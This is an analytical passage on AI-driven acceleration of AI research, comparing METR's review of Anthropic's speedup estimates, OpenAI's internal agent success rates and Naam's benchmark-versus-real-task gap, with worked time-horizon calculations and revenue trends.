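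### What Anthropic has told the public

Anthropic's own estimates rose during 2026:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Mythos Preview system card | "Well short of" a lasting doubling due to AI |
| August | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2, with more than 2 "plausible" |
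| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | A speedup of at least 1.5 |
| Before METR's assessment | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |

The April statement covers only the acceleration due to AI, whereas the 1.7 figure is the change in AECI slope from all causes. Anthropic also wrote in April that AI was speeding up engineering more than the choice of what to research.

From numbers in the private August report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic had some reason for caution, because it considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low. But the public version made the speedup seem smaller, and the estimate more certain, than the company's own researchers believed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research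 group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

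Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold since then depends on whether all acceleration counts or, as the April wording suggests, only the part due to AI. METR's central estimates of that part are 1.7 or 1.8, slightly below two, but the true value could easily be on either side. Kwa worries that such a threshold is reached late. If compute limits progress as much as Greenblatt thinks, R&D doubles in speed only once researchers work about 3.5 times as fast, and by then AI would be doing more than 90% of the coding.

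McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands relative to the policy.

### Who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project changed its published forecast the most, and now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Other forecasters had less to revise, or revised something other than a date.

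Cotra works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work. She concluded from the report that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That is a judgement about a threshold in the company's policy, not a forecast of when AI will be able to do the research alone.

Zvi changed his expectations only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, because he had already made the major changes. He was surprised that so many people were surprised. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate was far above that, and only the lowest figure METR considered likely comes close to it. nostalgebraist accepted that Anthropic had sped up but saw no reason to credit coding agents. If that is right, the report gives little reason to expect further acceleration.

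The disagreement about the next year is mostly about bottlenecks. METR found no significant ones, but its finding covers only the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident in the finding because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

In a post that Zvi quotes, Todd extended a different series, Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. He finds that if the trend continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the curve must eventually flatten because a share can't exceed 100%, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest to specify or check.

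## AI at work inside companies compared with the curves

METR limited its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the less well-specified tasks that their research staff give AI agents in everyday work. The tasks that agents can complete in this work are much shorter than METR's benchmark would suggest.

### How OpenAI counted successes

For its September 2026 post, OpenAI analysed real sessions in which its research staff, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, used coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Nobody did the tasks by hand to check these estimates, so an error could put a task in the wrong group. METR, by contrast, paid people to do most of its shorter tasks and timed them.

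OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which The Rundown AI notes limits how broadly the results can be read. If agents succeeded at 40 tasks out of 100, failed at 40 and left 20 unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. AI also tends to do best at tasks with a clear outcome, so the published rates may be too high.

The September rates counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one such intervention. In its November update, OpenAI gave rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

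| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had announced in September that it now had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The table is consistent with this claim, since the definition includes human direction, but it shows that agents usually still need that direction even on half-day jobs.

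The success rate also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A Russian press report on the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

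### Naam's comparison with the benchmark

Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but it covered only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Naam uses both companies' charts to argue that the curves describe benchmarks and are badly wrong about real work. He finds that agents with an 80% success rate complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

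Naam compares these lengths with estimates based on benchmarks. A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to estimate its 80% time horizon, which doubles with about every five points. This gives about six hours for Google, 41 times the real task length there, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real length. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario is more than 100 times too high.

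Naam's explanation is that benchmarks leave out much of what makes a job hard, such as an unclear request or a result that someone has to judge. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who built their models before any company had released such data. Now that the data exist, he wants forecasters to become "AI empiricists".

Naam recognises that exponential growth would soon close even a 100-fold gap, because that is only about seven doublings. His case against the forecasts therefore depends on his other finding, that the gap on real tasks is widening. He writes that the length of task agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

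The figure for Google may partly reflect a weakness of one model. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Argon, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, as a model for real-world coding, office work and cyber defence. But some Google employees doubted that its benchmark results matched what it could do, especially in programming, according to a Bloomberg report cited in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. Google stood by the model's performance (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*). If Google tuned Argon to the benchmarks, its ECI score overstates its real ability. That would widen the 41-fold gap, but it would not be evidence about other companies' models.

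Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI R&D are becoming automated, with people still involved, but it finds no significant acceleration of the work from end to end.

Neither chart covers Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable figures.

### Checking the 16 minutes

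OpenAI's two October rates allow a rough check with METR's formula, in which the odds of success are (h/t)^β. The middle of each band, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The odds are 0.852 (46% to 54%) and 0.538 (35% to 65%), and the length doubles from one band to the next, so

β = ln(0.852/0.538) / ln 2 ≈ 0.66

This gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is then

2.2 · (1/4)^(1/0.66) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes

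The exact match with Naam's figure is partly a coincidence, because he had raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. OpenAI's charts also cover several bands, so he had more data than these two rates. But the check supports his estimate of the level.

The size of his adjustment matters because impossible requests limit the success rate of even a perfect agent. If 10% of the tasks in both bands were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 51% and 39% of the rest, and the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. That is still about one-twelfth of a benchmark estimate of nine hours, so even a generous correction doesn't remove most of Naam's gap.

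His claim about growth holds up less well. Applying the same calculation to the March rates gives this comparison:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 80% horizon appears to grow as slowly as Naam describes, but both rates in the table of successes are far below 80%, so calculating it requires extending the curve far towards shorter tasks. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 or 10 minutes, respectively, while the 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

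At a 50% success rate, the evidence does not clearly show that real tasks fell further behind benchmarks. The best benchmark time horizon was about 12 hours in February, 14 times OpenAI's figure for real tasks in March. It was a reported 40 hours in the autumn, 18 times OpenAI's figure for October. The 12-hour estimate is too uncertain to establish that the gap widened.

The gap may have widened a little, judging by OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that this index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, that would be a doubling every 3.7 months, compared with five months for real tasks. If both rates continued, the gap would almost double in a year.

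Agents could well be improving more slowly when measured at an 80% success rate than at 50%. An agent that gets better at long tasks succeeds at more of them, but it still fails when a tool breaks or when nobody has told it what the researcher wants. Such failures matter much more to someone who needs an 80% success rate than to someone who accepts 50%.

### Why the same job has two lengths

Much of the gap may arise because people who know a project work much faster than the contractors METR timed. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as those contractors. Dividing his 33-fold gap by ten leaves a 3.3-fold gap, which is 1.7 doublings, or about seven months if each doubling takes four months.

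This correction applies only if OpenAI's estimates describe someone who knows the project. If they describe an average programmer instead, they would already resemble METR's timings, and the gap would reflect a real difference in how well agents do the work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) confirms that the November bands also used estimated human effort.

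AI 2027 also allowed for the difference between tasks on METR's scale and real tasks, using a factor of 20 in Lifland's forecast. A factor of 33 would add 0.7 doublings, or about three months. Naam's figure of more than 100-fold comes from comparing the scenario's task lengths on METR's scale directly with real tasks. Dividing it by 20 to make the same allowance leaves an overestimate of more than fivefold.

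Another reply is that staff delegate harder work as models improve. If researchers used to delegate routine scripts and now delegate unfamiliar bugs, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, because two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ a lot in difficulty for AI. In September, OpenAI reported that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

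But agents can also appear to improve because the mix of tasks has changed. In the same post, OpenAI reported notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring rises from 30% to 50% of all tasks and the rest are coding, the overall success rate climbs from 41% to 52% even though no agent has improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that such changes might explain part of its gain. To separate the two effects, each new model would have to attempt the same fixed sample of old tasks.

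### A constant gap and a widening one

If benchmark tasks stay 32 times as long as the real tasks that AI can complete, the forecasts need only a fixed delay. Since 32 = 2^5, real work is five doublings behind, and at four months per doubling that makes

5 × 4 = 20 months

The curve would keep its shape but shift later, by the same amount for day-long tasks as for year-long ones. If AI had been expected to complete month-long tasks in 2027, it would do so in 2028 or 2029 instead.

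A widening gap has a different effect. The table starts from a benchmark horizon of eight hours at 80% success and a real horizon of 15 minutes, which is 32 times shorter. It gives the time until each horizon reaches about one month of work, and then ten months.

| Target | Benchmark, doubling every 4 months | Real tasks, doubling every 4 months | Real tasks, doubling every 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
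| 160 hours | 17 months | 37 months | 75 months |
| 1,600 hours | 31 months | 51 months | 101 months |

If real tasks double as fast as the benchmark, they lag it by 20 months at both targets. If they double half as fast, they lag by nearly five years at the one-month target and nearly six at the ten-month target. The benchmark curve is therefore less useful for forecasts further ahead. If real tasks levelled off because some part of the work was hard to automate, forecasters could not use the benchmark to predict a date at all.

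Naam is therefore right to emphasize growth so heavily, but OpenAI's published rates for March and October don't establish that growth. At 50% success, they show a large gap that may be growing slowly, and they are too far from 80% to measure growth there well. The 80% figure matters more for forecasts of full automation, because a company that has to check every result still needs people to do it.

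### More activity and better results

OpenAI's staff use agents much more than the agents' success rates might suggest. The median researcher used just over $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. In October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae.

These figures measure effort, so an agent that runs all night on a wrong idea also raises them. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown. The company considers the amount of code easy to count but hard to interpret. Faster coding may only shift the delay to reviewing the code or choosing the next experiment. TechRadar describes this pattern at OpenAI, where researchers can build an experimental tool in one day instead of several,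 but work that looks finished often contains mistakes that people have to correct.

Changes in how people work together are somewhat better evidence. At OpenAI, agents were evidently answering questions that colleagues used to answer. The company reported in September that staff were asking fewer questions in a main technical support channel and, as far as it knew, were not asking them in another channel run by people instead. Several teams also had fewer visitors at their troubleshooting office hours, and one stopped holding them.

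Staff also say they value the agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In another survey, OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These trades were hypothetical, so staff did not have to bear the consequences of their answers.

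An agent can be worth this much even if it usually fails. Suppose it completes 35% of six-hour tasks, and a researcher spends half an hour describing each task and checking the result. The average saving is

0.35 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.6 hours

per task. The saving disappears if the failures are hard to spot, but not if the researcher can see at a glance that the code doesn't run. A large increase in use is therefore compatible with Naam's short horizons.

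The agents have contributed less to the ideas behind new models. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Some people who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's initial training developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

### Revenue as the vertical axis

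Money offers a way to measure AI's usefulness without choosing any tasks. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, since customers who pay more for AI are probably getting something more useful from it. In an analysis from the spring of 2026, he found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, had grown faster each year:

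| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 3.2-fold | 7.2 months |
| 2025 | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| Early 2026, annualised | 8-fold | 4 months |

By early 2026 revenue was doubling about as fast as METR's time horizon. This would be hard to explain if AI had improved only on tests. It also fits the 2025 survey, whose respondents forecast benchmark scores well but greatly underestimated revenue.

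Revenue can also grow without better models if a company sells the same model to more people or raises its price. A company can earn less from a better model if competition forces prices down, and Todd thinks prices are more likely to be below the value customers get than above it. Unreleased models bring in nothing from customers, so revenue wouldn't reflect progress that a company keeps for its own research.

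Growth rates measured over short periods can be especially misleading. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could last, because there was not enough computing power to serve so many new customers. He also pointed out that some of the faster growth in the total came from Anthropic's rising share of it.

Todd also watches the price of renting computing power as a market signal, which should rise if AI workers become more valuable faster than companies can add chips. The price had typically fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. A leading chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, while an American office worker cost about $50 an hour, so he thought the price had plenty of room to rise. A shortage of chips would also raise the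 price, even if AI stopped improving.

Revenue also has a ceiling, unlike a time horizon. If the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew eightfold every year from its 2025 level of $30.4 billion, it would pass $15 trillion by the end of 2028, about half the size of the US economy. Growth would have to slow long before then, even if the models kept improving.
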